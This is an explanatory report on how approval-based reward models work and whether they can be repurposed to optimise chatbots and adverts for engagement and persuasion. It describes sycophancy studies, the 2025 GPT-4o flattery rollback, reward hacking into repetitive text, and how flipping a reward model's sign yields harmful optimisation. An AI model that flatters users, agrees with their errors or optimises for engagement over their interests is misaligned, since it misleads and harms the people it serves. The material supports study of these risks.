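# Can Reward Models Trained on Human Approval Be Used to Optimise Persuasion and Engagement?

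## What is a reward model of human approval, and how is it used as a target?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a piece of text and returns a numerical score. Companies that make AI chatbots use reward models in post-training, meaning any training they apply to a language model after it has learned to predict text. Before post-training, a model only continues documents. If asked who was president in 2006, it may produce rambling, unrelated web text, whereas a post-trained model answers and stops. Post-training needs some measure of which answers are better. Developers can write a rule for this in a few kinds of task, such as arithmetic, where answers are right or wrong, and programming, where code can be tested. Nobody has such a rule for a tactful letter or a clear explanation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der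 Schaar, 2025) formally describes text generation as looking like a standard decision problem without the reward, which developers have to learn from data.

Developers usually use human approval as a stand-in for what they want from a chatbot. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which response they will pick, and the developer trains the chatbot to score well on those predictions. Engineers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The reward model, here called an approval model (often "preference model" in the literature), remains usable after training. Anyone who has the file can run it on any text, from any chatbot, for any purpose. This raises the worry that a developer who trains or publishes an approval model has also built a target for making AI more persuasive or harder to stop talking to.

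### From comparisons to scores

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, describes the human judgements used to train a reward model. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a language model and at each turn chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. In a second task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more *harmful* reply. The first batch contained 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmfulness comparisons.

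The researchers mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant. They told the crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. Crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers agreed on the better reply only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An approval model learns from these quick side-by-side judgements, so whatever influences them also influences its score.

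To turn choices into scores, developers nearly always use a rule that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a hidden strength, and A beats B with a probability equal to A's share of the two strengths combined. If A is three times as strong as B, it wins three times in four. The textbook version, from Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes each strength as e raised to the power of a score r, which gives:

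P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If two responses to the same prompt have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer either one. The predicted chance that the person will prefer the higher-scoring response is 73% with a gap of 1 point, 88% with a gap of 2 and 95% with a gap of 3. Only the gap affects the prediction, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing, and a score of 4.2 is meaningful only when compared with the score of another response to the same prompt. Chess ratings work the same way, and Bai and colleagues report that one point of score corresponds to about 174 points on the Elo scale.

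The reward model, which produces r, is a language model with a small extra layer that converts its internal state at the end of the text into a single number. During training, the developer feeds it a prompt with the chosen and rejected responses and computes a loss, −log P(chosen preferred to rejected). If the chosen response's score leads by 2, the loss is 0.13 and the update changes the model little. If it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13 and the update raises the chosen response's score relative to the other's. Developers usually make one pass through the data because further passes tend to make the model memorise particular pairs.

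The resulting probabilities can be quite accurate. When Bai and colleagues tested models trained only on helpfulness data, crowdworkers preferred the higher-scoring reply about as often as the rule predicted. That holds for text like the training data and for people like those crowdworkers.

"Human approval" has also become a loose description of what reward models predict. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes reward models trained on 26 million comparisons. Human annotators checked a small core of these, and language models and earlier reward models then did most of the sorting, guided by the human labels. Much of what such a reward model predicts is therefore other models' estimates of human approval.

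### Picking the best of several responses

The simplest way to use the score is best-of-n selection, which means generating n candidate responses and showing the user only the one the reward model scores highest. For example, if a tenant asks a chatbot for a note to the landlord about a broken boiler, the chatbot might draft four notes and show the tenant only the one with the highest score.

- A polite note that describes the fault and asks for a repair date scores 0.7.
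- A note that threatens legal action in its first line scores 0.3.
- A polite note that forgets to ask for anything scores 0.5.
- A three-page history of the boiler scores 0.2.

The tenant sees only the first. (The story is invented, but the four scores are the first row of a worked table in Lambert.) If these are Bradley–Terry scores, the highest-scoring response has a modest lead, with a 55% chance of being preferred to the second and a 62% chance of being preferred to the last. This selection does not change the chatbot, and anyone who can draw several responses and run a reward model can do it without access to the chatbot's weights. A related method, rejection sampling, also trains the chatbot on the highest-scoring responses, typically with 10 to 30 or more candidates per prompt.

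More candidates mean stronger selection, and researchers measure the strength by how far the selected output drifts from what the chatbot would have written unaided. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Take the responses that selection actually delivers, work out how many times likelier selection made each one, and average the logarithms. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-n the standard formula is:

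distance = log n − (n − 1)/n

| Candidates (n) | Distance (nats) | Typical rise in likelihood of a delivered response | Highest possible win rate over one unselected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.9 times | 80% |
| 12 | 1.57 | 4.8 times | 92% |
| 20 | 2.05 | 7.7 times | 95% |

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Selection can at most deliver the better output every time, which is a distance of 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n rises. The formula is close to the true distance for long responses, where a chatbot would hardly ever write the same text twice.

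The last column of the table comes from their other bound, n/(n+1), which limits how often the best of n candidates can beat one ordinary response by the reward model's own score. If one ordinary response is added to the n candidates, each of the n+1 is equally likely to score highest, so the ordinary one comes top once in n+1 times. Returns diminish quickly, since going from 4 candidates to 20 takes five times the computation but raises the maximum win rate only from 80% to 95%.

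### Training towards the score

Reinforcement learning against a reward model changes the chatbot's weights. The chatbot writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers repeat this over many thousands of prompts. The objective is:

maximise: average score − β × KL(trained model ‖ original model)

The second term, the KL penalty, discourages the trained model from drifting away from the original. It grows when the trained model often produces responses that the original would rarely write, and β sets its weight. Developers use it because a reward model only approximates human approval and may be unreliable on text unlike its training data. Without some restraint, training can produce responses that score well but read as nonsense. Lambert gives repeated text and sudden switches of language as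 examples, and reports that most RLHF systems still use the KL penalty in 2026.

The model that exactly optimises this objective multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A one-point lead in score multiplies a response's relative odds by 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Responses that the original model could never produce stay at zero probability in both cases, so in theory the score only reweights what the chatbot could already say. With a small β, however, the reweighting can be so large that this limit hardly matters.

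In practice the penalty is sometimes very small. Bai and colleagues set theirs at 0.001 per nat and typically saw distances below 100 nats, so it lowered the score by less than a tenth of a point. They thought it might have been unnecessary. Reinforcement learning can also move a model much further from its starting point than selection can. By the best-of-n formula, selection would need about 60,000 candidates per prompt to reach a distance of just 10 nats. For much of Bai and colleagues' training, the score rose roughly with the square root of the distance, so doubling the gain took about four times the distance.

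### Approval, engagement and belief change

The same training method works whatever the score stands for. The Bradley–Terry rule requires pairs of responses with a winner, which can be the response that raters preferred, the one that drew a reply, or the one that shifted opinion more. The loss and training code stay the same, but the data change, and so does the behaviour of the optimised chatbot. Researchers have built reward models for engagement and attitude change as well as for approval.

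In an invented example, a woman who opposes a congestion charge in her city asks a chatbot whether such charges reduce traffic. The reply sets out the evidence in four tidy paragraphs, including where studies disagree, and ends there.

- **Approval:** raters prefer this reply to the chatbot's other draft 85 times in 100, a lead of about 1.7 points.
- **Engagement:** nine in ten people who receive it close the window, because they have what they came for.
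- **Belief change:** researchers ask readers, before and after, how far they agree that the city should introduce the charge. On a scale from 0 to 100 the average answer moves by one point.

The same text scores very well on the first target, badly on the second, and close to zero on the third. Small edits would change that order. Cutting the reply short and ending it with "One city's scheme backfired badly. Want to know why?" would make more people stay, though raters may find it irritating. Dropping the disagreements between studies and arguing hard for the charge may shift the average opinion by several points, but readers who dislike being lectured would mark the reply down.

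The three kinds of data also come from different sources. Approval data come from people judging responses. Engagement data come from logs of behaviour, which are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Lambert lists page view time, closing a tab and repeating a question as proxies, and warns against using them without considering how they interact with the setting they come from. A repeated question counts as continued conversation even when the user is repeating it because the first answer failed. Belief-change data require someone to measure an opinion, usually twice or against a comparison group, and few chatbot companies would already have such measurements.

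The three targets overlap somewhat. In Anthropic's interface, the conversation continued from the reply the crowdworker chose, so a vote for the better answer was also, to a small degree, a vote for the conversation the crowdworker wanted to continue. The amount of overlap has to be measured in real data and can't be derived from the mathematics.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. Manipulation is the unfair kind, which works by deceiving people, concealing things from them or exploiting their weaknesses rather than by giving them reasons they can inspect. A doctor who talks a patient into taking a drug by showing him the trial results has persuaded him without manipulating him. It would be manipulation if the doctor invented the results or waited until the patient was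 frightened and exhausted, even if the drug was the right one.

Developers sometimes want chatbots to be persuasive. Bai and colleagues hoped for a chatbot that would answer a harmful request by explaining the harm and perhaps trying to talk the person out of it, an ideal they nicknamed the "hostage negotiator". A chatbot also needs to be able to change people's minds to tutor them well.

A belief-change score measures how far an opinion moved but not what moved it, so a five-point shift caused by a fabricated statistic scores the same as one caused by an accurate statistic. A developer who cares about the difference has to add something else to the target, such as a fact-checker. Even a fact-checker would miss a message in which every sentence is true but the selection of facts is misleading.

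### Anthropic's warning from 2022

Concern that approval models could be used to influence people is as old as the models' use in chatbots. Bai and colleagues wrote at the end of their paper that preference modelling and RLHF had worked strikingly well, and that people could legitimately fear their use for censorship, fraud and misinformation. They also worried about ordinary commercial uses, "especially if optimization for objectives like user engagement and persuasion are mixed together". At the crudest level, they added, anyone who can optimise for "harmless" can "flip the sign" and produce a harmful system.

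Anyone with the published reward model can reverse its preferences by flipping the sign of its scores. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, this turns an 88% preference for the safer reply into an 88% preference for the more dangerous one, and selection or training with the flipped scores will then favour dangerous replies. This has happened by accident. Researchers fine-tuning the early language model GPT-2 on human preferences introduced a bug that reversed the sign, which optimised the model for negative sentiment while keeping its language natural. Anthropic's harmlessness data may suit this kind of reversal because crowdworkers kept choosing the worse reply, so the data cover bad behaviour thoroughly but contain little about what an excellent answer to a harmful request looks like.

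To add engagement or persuasion to the target, a developer would need a second score that measures it, because reversing the sign of an approval score only produces a measure of disapproval. Combining the two scores in a weighted sum is trivial once both exist. Here the warning is mainly about the technique, and it applies to a published approval model only if approval already tracks engagement or persuasion closely enough to substitute for them. A model trained on the combined score might also be harder to notice than one trained on a reversed score, since it would still be polite and useful.

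A page earlier, the same paper argues for openness. It accepts that language models can do harm but says that this concern does not seem to apply to alignment data, and the researchers released their helpfulness comparisons. This is in tension with the remark about flipping the sign, because anyone with such comparisons can train a reward model and then flip its sign.

Many others have since published finished approval models. Liu and colleagues released eight, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the smallest can run on an ordinary laptop. An earlier model from the same company, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, was trained on just 80,000 pairs and is the most downloaded of the dedicated reward models examined in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). The same study describes InternLM2-7B-Reward, whose developers trained it on more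 than 2.4 million pairs from humans and AI and balanced helpfulness against harmlessness.

The chip company NVIDIA released one of the larger reward models, *Qwen3 Nemotron 235B A22B GenRM 2603* (2026), in March 2026 under a licence that permits commercial use. It takes a conversation with two candidate replies and returns a helpfulness score for each, plus a ranking. NVIDIA used it to train one of its own chatbots. *URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B* is a smaller model on Hugging Face, the site that hosts most of these models. Its page includes sample code for scoring two responses and lists 62,006 downloads in one month. Demand for existing reward models comes partly from the cost of collecting new human comparisons, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Lambert notes that many teams new to RLHF skip that step and use an existing reward model.

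## What do approval models reward besides good answers?

An approval model learns to reward any feature that helps predict which reply people will pick, whether or not that feature makes the reply better. If longer replies won more often because they contained more information, the model may learn to reward length itself, and so give padded replies higher scores. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) calls such features shortcuts. Its examples include wordiness, an agreeable tone and sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user who needs correcting. People have long used flattery and a confident manner to persuade others, so it matters how strongly approval models reward them.

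### Sycophancy in early approval data

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found that five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all tended to defer to their users. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

The researchers tested whether human feedback had encouraged this, using 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness comparisons that Bai and colleagues had published, now part of the HH-RLHF collection. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's own views. A simple statistical model used these labels to predict the crowdworkers' choices and got 71.3% of unseen pairs right, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter approval model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs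 was one of the best predictors of winning. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthful replies also won more often.

The researchers next examined the approval model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They collected 266 misconceptions and compared replies that agreed with the user to replies that corrected the mistake. The approval model scored the agreeing reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison favoured the agreeing replies, because each was the best of 4,096 drafts and the bare corrections gave no reasons. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing replies, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time.

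Crowdworkers also tended to choose the explained corrections, and they too became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging replies to somebody else's mistake, so vanity can't explain their errors. Without internet access, they apparently couldn't always tell whether a well-argued reply was true.

Optimising against this approval model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 candidate replies (best-of-n selection) made the chatbot less likely to adopt users' wrong answers or repeat their mistakes. During reinforcement learning, the chatbot gave flattering feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. The approval model selected less sycophantic replies when Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers at the start of each conversation. Anyone running a published approval model can add such a request, and could presumably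 ask for flattery just as easily.

### Changing one feature at a time

In ordinary preference data, different features occur together. A reply full of technical terms may also be more accurate, so counting which replies people chose can't show whether they liked the jargon or the accuracy. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) separated features by rewriting answers. GPT-4o answered a question, rewrote the answer to add one feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites isolates the feature fairly well, because both carry the same traces of rewriting. The study used 100 questions for each of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. One sycophantic rewrite begins "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!"

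Three people judged each pair. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions required expertise, which makes that result less independent. They then scored the pairs with four reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, including Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. All four were trained on the same Skywork pairs. The researchers also asked three general-purpose language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to pick the better reply.

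The reward models chose the padded version 60% of the time, compared with 34% for people, and the jargon-heavy version about 47% of the time, compared with 21%. In the pairs testing vagueness, they chose the vague version about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. Both the models and people chose lists about 90% of the time. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39% of pairs.

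The jargon result shows how a reward model can learn a shortcut. When only one of two replies in the Skywork training data contained jargon, that reply won 54% of the time. But when Bharadwaj and colleagues isolated jargon from other features, people mostly rejected it. Jargon had apparently accompanied something people wanted, and the reward models learned to reward the jargon instead.

People chose the flattering version in about half the sycophancy pairs, and the reward models chose it slightly less often. But the models often chose flattery on different questions than people did. Their choices differed from the human majority's in 41% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. Some of this disagreement reflects divided opinion among the raters, since the published agreement figures imply that all three agreed on only about a fifth of these pairs.

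The language models used as judges favoured flattery far more, choosing it in roughly 75–85% of pairs. Language models now do much of the labelling for newer approval models, as they did for Skywork-Reward-V2. A developer who replaces human raters with such judges may therefore end up with an approval model that rewards sycophancy more than one trained on human ratings would.

### Length, confidence and agreement in newer reward models

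In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and one from the Allen Institute for AI. On school mathematics problems, an older model built on the language model DeBERTa favoured long answers. Several newer models favoured short ones, sometimes scoring a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

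Length bias is hard to remove, partly because longer replies often contain more information. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), some of the link between length and score is therefore legitimate, and correcting one bias can push training towards another.

All five models still rewarded confidence. Fein and colleagues began some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Every model tended to score a wrong answer higher without this hedge. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Training a chatbot on such scores would encourage it to sound sure when it isn't, though this alone doesn't establish that it would change more minds.

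To measure agreement with users, the researchers kept only questions on which a reward model ranked the correct answer highest when the user offered no opinion. They then added a user's suggestion. An ideal reward model would favour the suggested answer if and only if it was correct.

| Reward model | Sides with a wrong suggestion | Sides with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
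| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | Over 99% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

The hedging penalty was fairly easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues took a reward model's average internal state over hedged answers and subtracted its average over plain ones, which gave a direction that represents hedging. They then removed the component along this direction from each internal state before the model computed its score. Afterwards the models favoured plain answers on questions they had ranked correctly and hedged answers on questions they had got wrong.

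The same method failed for sycophancy because it could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without harmful side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. In the reward models' internal states, agreement overlapped with useful signs of a good answer.

### Do raters want agreement when the user is wrong?

A common explanation for sycophantic chatbots is that people like agreement and vote for it, which teaches approval models to reward it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., Meta, October 2026) tested this explanation on three collections of human choices. HH-RLHF contains votes by Anthropic's crowdworkers. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors compare replies from two models and vote. For Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four replies, which were meant to capture diverse values.

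A chatbot should agree with a user who is right, but earlier studies often counted all agreement as sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore had a language model judge whether each user claim was valid and place each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. They graded 41,783 conversations in which the user made at least one claim. The margin in the table below is the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

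| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred reply less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| **Overall margin** | **+10.6%** | **+8.6%** | **+1.5%** |
| Margin on valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Margin on invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

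Ties were the most common result in all three collections, and much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user deserved it. If raters simply liked agreement, the margin for it would be large everywhere, including where the user was wrong. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, such as a user's mistaken account of who was at fault in a quarrel, Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured the more agreeable reply, but Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Even in Chatbot Arena, the margin for agreement was −3.5% when users were wrong but seemed open to correction.

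The results for these smaller categories are less certain than the totals. The researchers reported any category with more than 100 comparisons, and in categories near that size, chance alone could move the margin by more than ten points. The −2.3% is best read as no clear preference, while the +23.4% is harder to attribute to chance. The grading is also imprecise. Two other language models confirmed the overall direction in all three collections, but the graders often disagreed about which reply in a pair was more agreeable.

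The study also counted how often raters chose replies that wrongly agreed with the user instead of challenging them. In most pairs, both replies had this fault or neither did. When only one did, the published percentages imply that raters chose it 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. Raters were better at rejecting replies with the opposite fault. When only one reply wrongly challenged the user, Chatbot Arena voters chose it about 26% of the time. A chatbot that can't tell whether its user is mistaken would therefore tend to score better by agreeing.

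This weakens the claim that human feedback in general teaches flattery. Much seems to depend on who the raters are, what they are judging and what the developer asks them to do. Approval models could still learn to reward flattery, however. A reward model trained mostly on users who were right may learn to favour agreement even when users are wrong, which would fit the failures that Fein and colleagues measured. Bhattacharjee and colleagues could not test this directly because they studied the human choices without training reward models on them.

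They did find two other sources of inappropriate agreement. First, they trained a small Llama model using a language-model judge instructed to emphasise values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Averaged over 20 such values, the trained model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of its replies, compared with 36.9% when the judge's instructions emphasised the opposite values. The researchers had chosen these values because they seemed likely to cause the problem. Among 20 randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. Second, in a separate test of 14 finished chatbots, placing a short profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points without any further training.

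### How a slight preference grows in training

Even a slight preference for agreement can have a large effect once a developer trains against it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the conditions. Imagine sorting a chatbot's possible replies to a mistaken user into those that agree and those that correct. If all the agreeing replies share one score and all the correcting replies share another, ideal training with a KL penalty of weight β gives:

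new odds of agreeing = old odds of agreeing × exp(score gap / β)

Suppose the chatbot initially agrees with a false belief in 30% of its replies, and raters choose the agreeing reply 55 times in 100. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, that preference corresponds to a score gap of 0.2. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 7.4, and the chatbot then agrees in 76% of its replies. If raters instead chose the correcting reply 55 times in 100, the chatbot would agree in about 5%. The result also depends on the starting rate. With raters favouring agreement as in the first case, a chatbot that initially agreed in 1 reply in 1,000 would still agree in fewer than 1 in 100 after training.

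Real scores vary within each group. Shapira and colleagues show that the gap between the two average scores determines the direction of change under light training, but under heavy training a few replies with extreme scores can reverse it. A majority of raters preferring agreement doesn't determine the direction either, because a few comparisons that agreeing replies lose by a wide margin can outweigh many that they win narrowly.

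They then measured the gap in public reward models. For questions where a user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and compared the average scores. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30–40% of questions. Best-of-n selection made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. This split may help explain why Sharma and colleagues saw some kinds of sycophancy rise and others fall.

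### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people then used each week. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and the next day began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

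The update had combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI thought that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company added that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had produced replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

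Unlike the paired comparisons behind most approval models, thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes come from the user, who may have a personal stake in the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters who wrote the prompt will produce more sycophantic reward models, partly because they may believe a mistake it contains. A user who asks whether to quit a job and start a doubtful business will find it hard to notice that an encouraging answer is bad advice, and will often vote long before finding out.

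The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations before launch, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on the launch tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But that trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which overlapped with the feedback OpenAI had just used to train the update. A model that had learned to please users would therefore be likely to pass. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users.

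The episode is good evidence that a signal of user approval can push a widely used chatbot towards flattery when nothing else in the reward counteracts it. It is weaker evidence of how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data contributed, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report results for a version of the update trained without that data.

The company promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good. It also said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Measuring that satisfaction by counting returning users would be easier than asking people weeks later whether the advice was good, but it would change the target from approval to engagement.

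## Can a reward model make a chatbot or an advert more engaging?

Trials with real users show that a reward model can make chatbots and adverts more engaging. Companies ran these trials with engagement models, which are trained on what people do, such as replying, clicking or coming back another day, rather than on which response they say they prefer. The two most detailed accounts come from Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with AI characters, and Meta, which used clicks to train a model that writes adverts. Both companies were testing their own products and stood to gain from a good result.

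### Chai's chatbots

By early 2023, Chai's app had millions of daily users, who talked to chatbots playing friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) set out to make these chatbots more entertaining. Paid annotators were expensive and found it hard to judge how engaging a reply was, so the researchers took their labels from the app's records. By Chai Research's count, the app served over 70 million replies a day. Users asked for a new version of about 20% of them and gave star ratings to 1%, and about 6 million conversations ended each day.

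The main labelling rule treats the last few replies in a conversation as the ones that lost the user's interest. The researchers pick a number K, then label the last K replies 0 and the earlier ones 1. If K is 2 and the chatbot gives 11 replies, the first nine count as engaging and the last two don't. The rule is crude because a user who leaves to catch a bus produces the same labels as one who leaves out of boredom, but much of this noise should average out over millions of conversations. A second rule labels a reply 0 if the user asks for a new version, and a third uses the star ratings.

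The reward model was usually the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. It learned to estimate the probability that a reply would get the label 1, so it didn't need pairs of replies or the Bradley–Terry rule. The chatbot was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that Chai had fine-tuned on novels. The app used best-of-n selection with four candidate replies to each user message.

Irvine and colleagues randomly split users between the chatbot with the reward model and the same chatbot without it, then compared conversation lengths over at least 12 hours. They ran a 30-day test of the most promising reward models, with at least 10,000 new users in each group.

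Between 62,000 and 24 million training examples, each tenfold increase added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, which reached about 50% at 24 million. About 14 points of that gain came from letting the reward model read more of the conversation. Making the reward model ten times larger added only about 5 points. Showing the best of 16 candidates instead of the best of 4 lengthened conversations by a further 14%, but Chai kept to 4 because of the cost and the wait. Each second of delay shortened conversations by about 3%.

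The paper's abstract reports conversations up to 70% longer, but no single test reached that figure. The largest gain from adding a reward model was about 51%, using four candidates. Combining this with the 14% gain from using 16 candidates gives about 71%, which may be the source of the abstract's figure. The paper is unfinished, with an "X" where some results should be.

The reward model also worked on a second chatbot, a version of GPT-J fine-tuned by other developers. This chatbot's conversations were 16% longer than those of Chai's own, and adding the reward model raised the difference to 54%. An engagement model can therefore work on chatbots other than the one it was first paired with, at least when they are closely related.

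### Longer chats and returning users

Chai's main goal was retention, which it measured as the share of new users who sent a message 30 days after joining. The 30-day test compared three reward models, each of which predicted a different behaviour. The table shows the change relative to using no reward model.

| Behaviour the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a new reply | Retention at day 30 |
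|---|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The reward model that produced the longest conversations had the smallest effect on retention. This may be because a confusing or incomplete reply can prolong a conversation, whereas a request for a new reply is a fairly direct sign of dissatisfaction. The margins of error are about 4.5 points, so the difference between the first two retention figures is probably real, but the difference between the second and third could be chance. A developer who optimised only for conversation length would have missed more than half of the available gain in retention.

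Chai published only relative changes, so a 30% increase could mean that 13 users in 100 came back instead of 10, or 39 instead of 30. The second would matter much more to the company and its users.

Irvine and colleagues announced that they were releasing the study's models, code and all its anonymised conversations and labels, hoping that others would build engaging chatbots too. Chai AI's *gpt2_base_retry_and_continue_5m_reward_model* is a 510-megabyte file on Hugging Face, small enough for an ordinary laptop. ChaiML's *gpt2_xl_retry_and_continue_12m_reward_model* (2023) is a larger version. Both licences forbid commercial use, but a working engagement model has been available to download since 2023, and anyone with a busy chat app could collect similar labels.

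### Adverts trained on clicks

Meta's advertising software includes a tool that rewrites adverts. An advertiser enters text, a language model suggests variations, and the advertiser chooses up to five versions to run. The tool's first language models learned by imitating example rewrites. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor, AdLlama, trained to write text that would attract clicks, using a method called reinforcement learning with performance feedback.

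Advertisers on Facebook had already tested several human-written texts for the same advert, keeping the image, title and target audience fixed. Jiang and colleagues used texts with at least 2,000 views each to build about 7 million pairs of adverts that differed only in their text. The winner in each pair was the advert with the higher click-through rate, the share of views that led to a click. They trained a reward model on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry rule.

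On pairs it hadn't seen, the reward model picked the winner only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The labels are partly luck. A text with 2,000 views and a 3% click-through rate gets about 60 clicks, give or take 8, so two equally good texts could easily end up 10 clicks apart. A reward model can't predict that luck, so 57% may understate how well it had learned what attracts clicks.

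The researchers next trained the language model against this score using reinforcement learning with the usual KL penalty. They also penalised length because the model tended to write adverts that were too long. Even so, after a certain amount of training, the score kept rising while the text became repetitive or irrelevant. They used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small round of human ratings to help choose which saved version of the model to use.

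In a ten-week trial in early 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to either AdLlama or the latest imitation model. AdLlama raised advertisers' click-through rates by 6.7% (p = 0.0296), from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%, or about two more clicks per thousand views. The published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from just under 1% to about 13%, so the trial is good evidence that clicks rose but leaves the size of the increase uncertain.

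The result comes from comparing two AI models, so it doesn't show how AdLlama's adverts would do against human-written ones. It also measures the effect of the whole tool. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more variations, and Meta's delivery system favours whichever variation does best, so some of the extra clicks may have come from having more versions to choose from. AI-written text also ran only if advertisers selected it.

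### From clicks to purchases

Jiang and colleagues noted that clicks usually stand in for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear training signal. In *RELATE*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese search company Baidu instead used a reward model that predicts how often a view leads to both a click and a conversion, meaning an action the advertiser wants, such as a purchase. In a live test, this rate was 9.19% higher than with Baidu's older system. A model trained by imitation had raised it by 5.25%, so the advantage over imitation was closer to 4%. Wang and colleagues call the improvement statistically significant but don't give the number of users or the length of the test, so this is weaker evidence than the AdLlama trial.

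In their offline experiments, adding the conversion reward to basic checks on length and format raised the predicted conversion rate from 0.13% to 0.45%, but lowered a combined score for accuracy, relevance and compliance with advertising rules from 0.88 to 0.66. When the researchers also rewarded those qualities and variety, the combined score rose to 0.94 and the predicted conversion rate fell to 0.20%. Much of the apparent gain had come from text that the other rewards penalised. Some of it may also not have been real, because these conversion rates are the reward model's own predictions.

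### Hearts, goodbyes and Meta's AI characters

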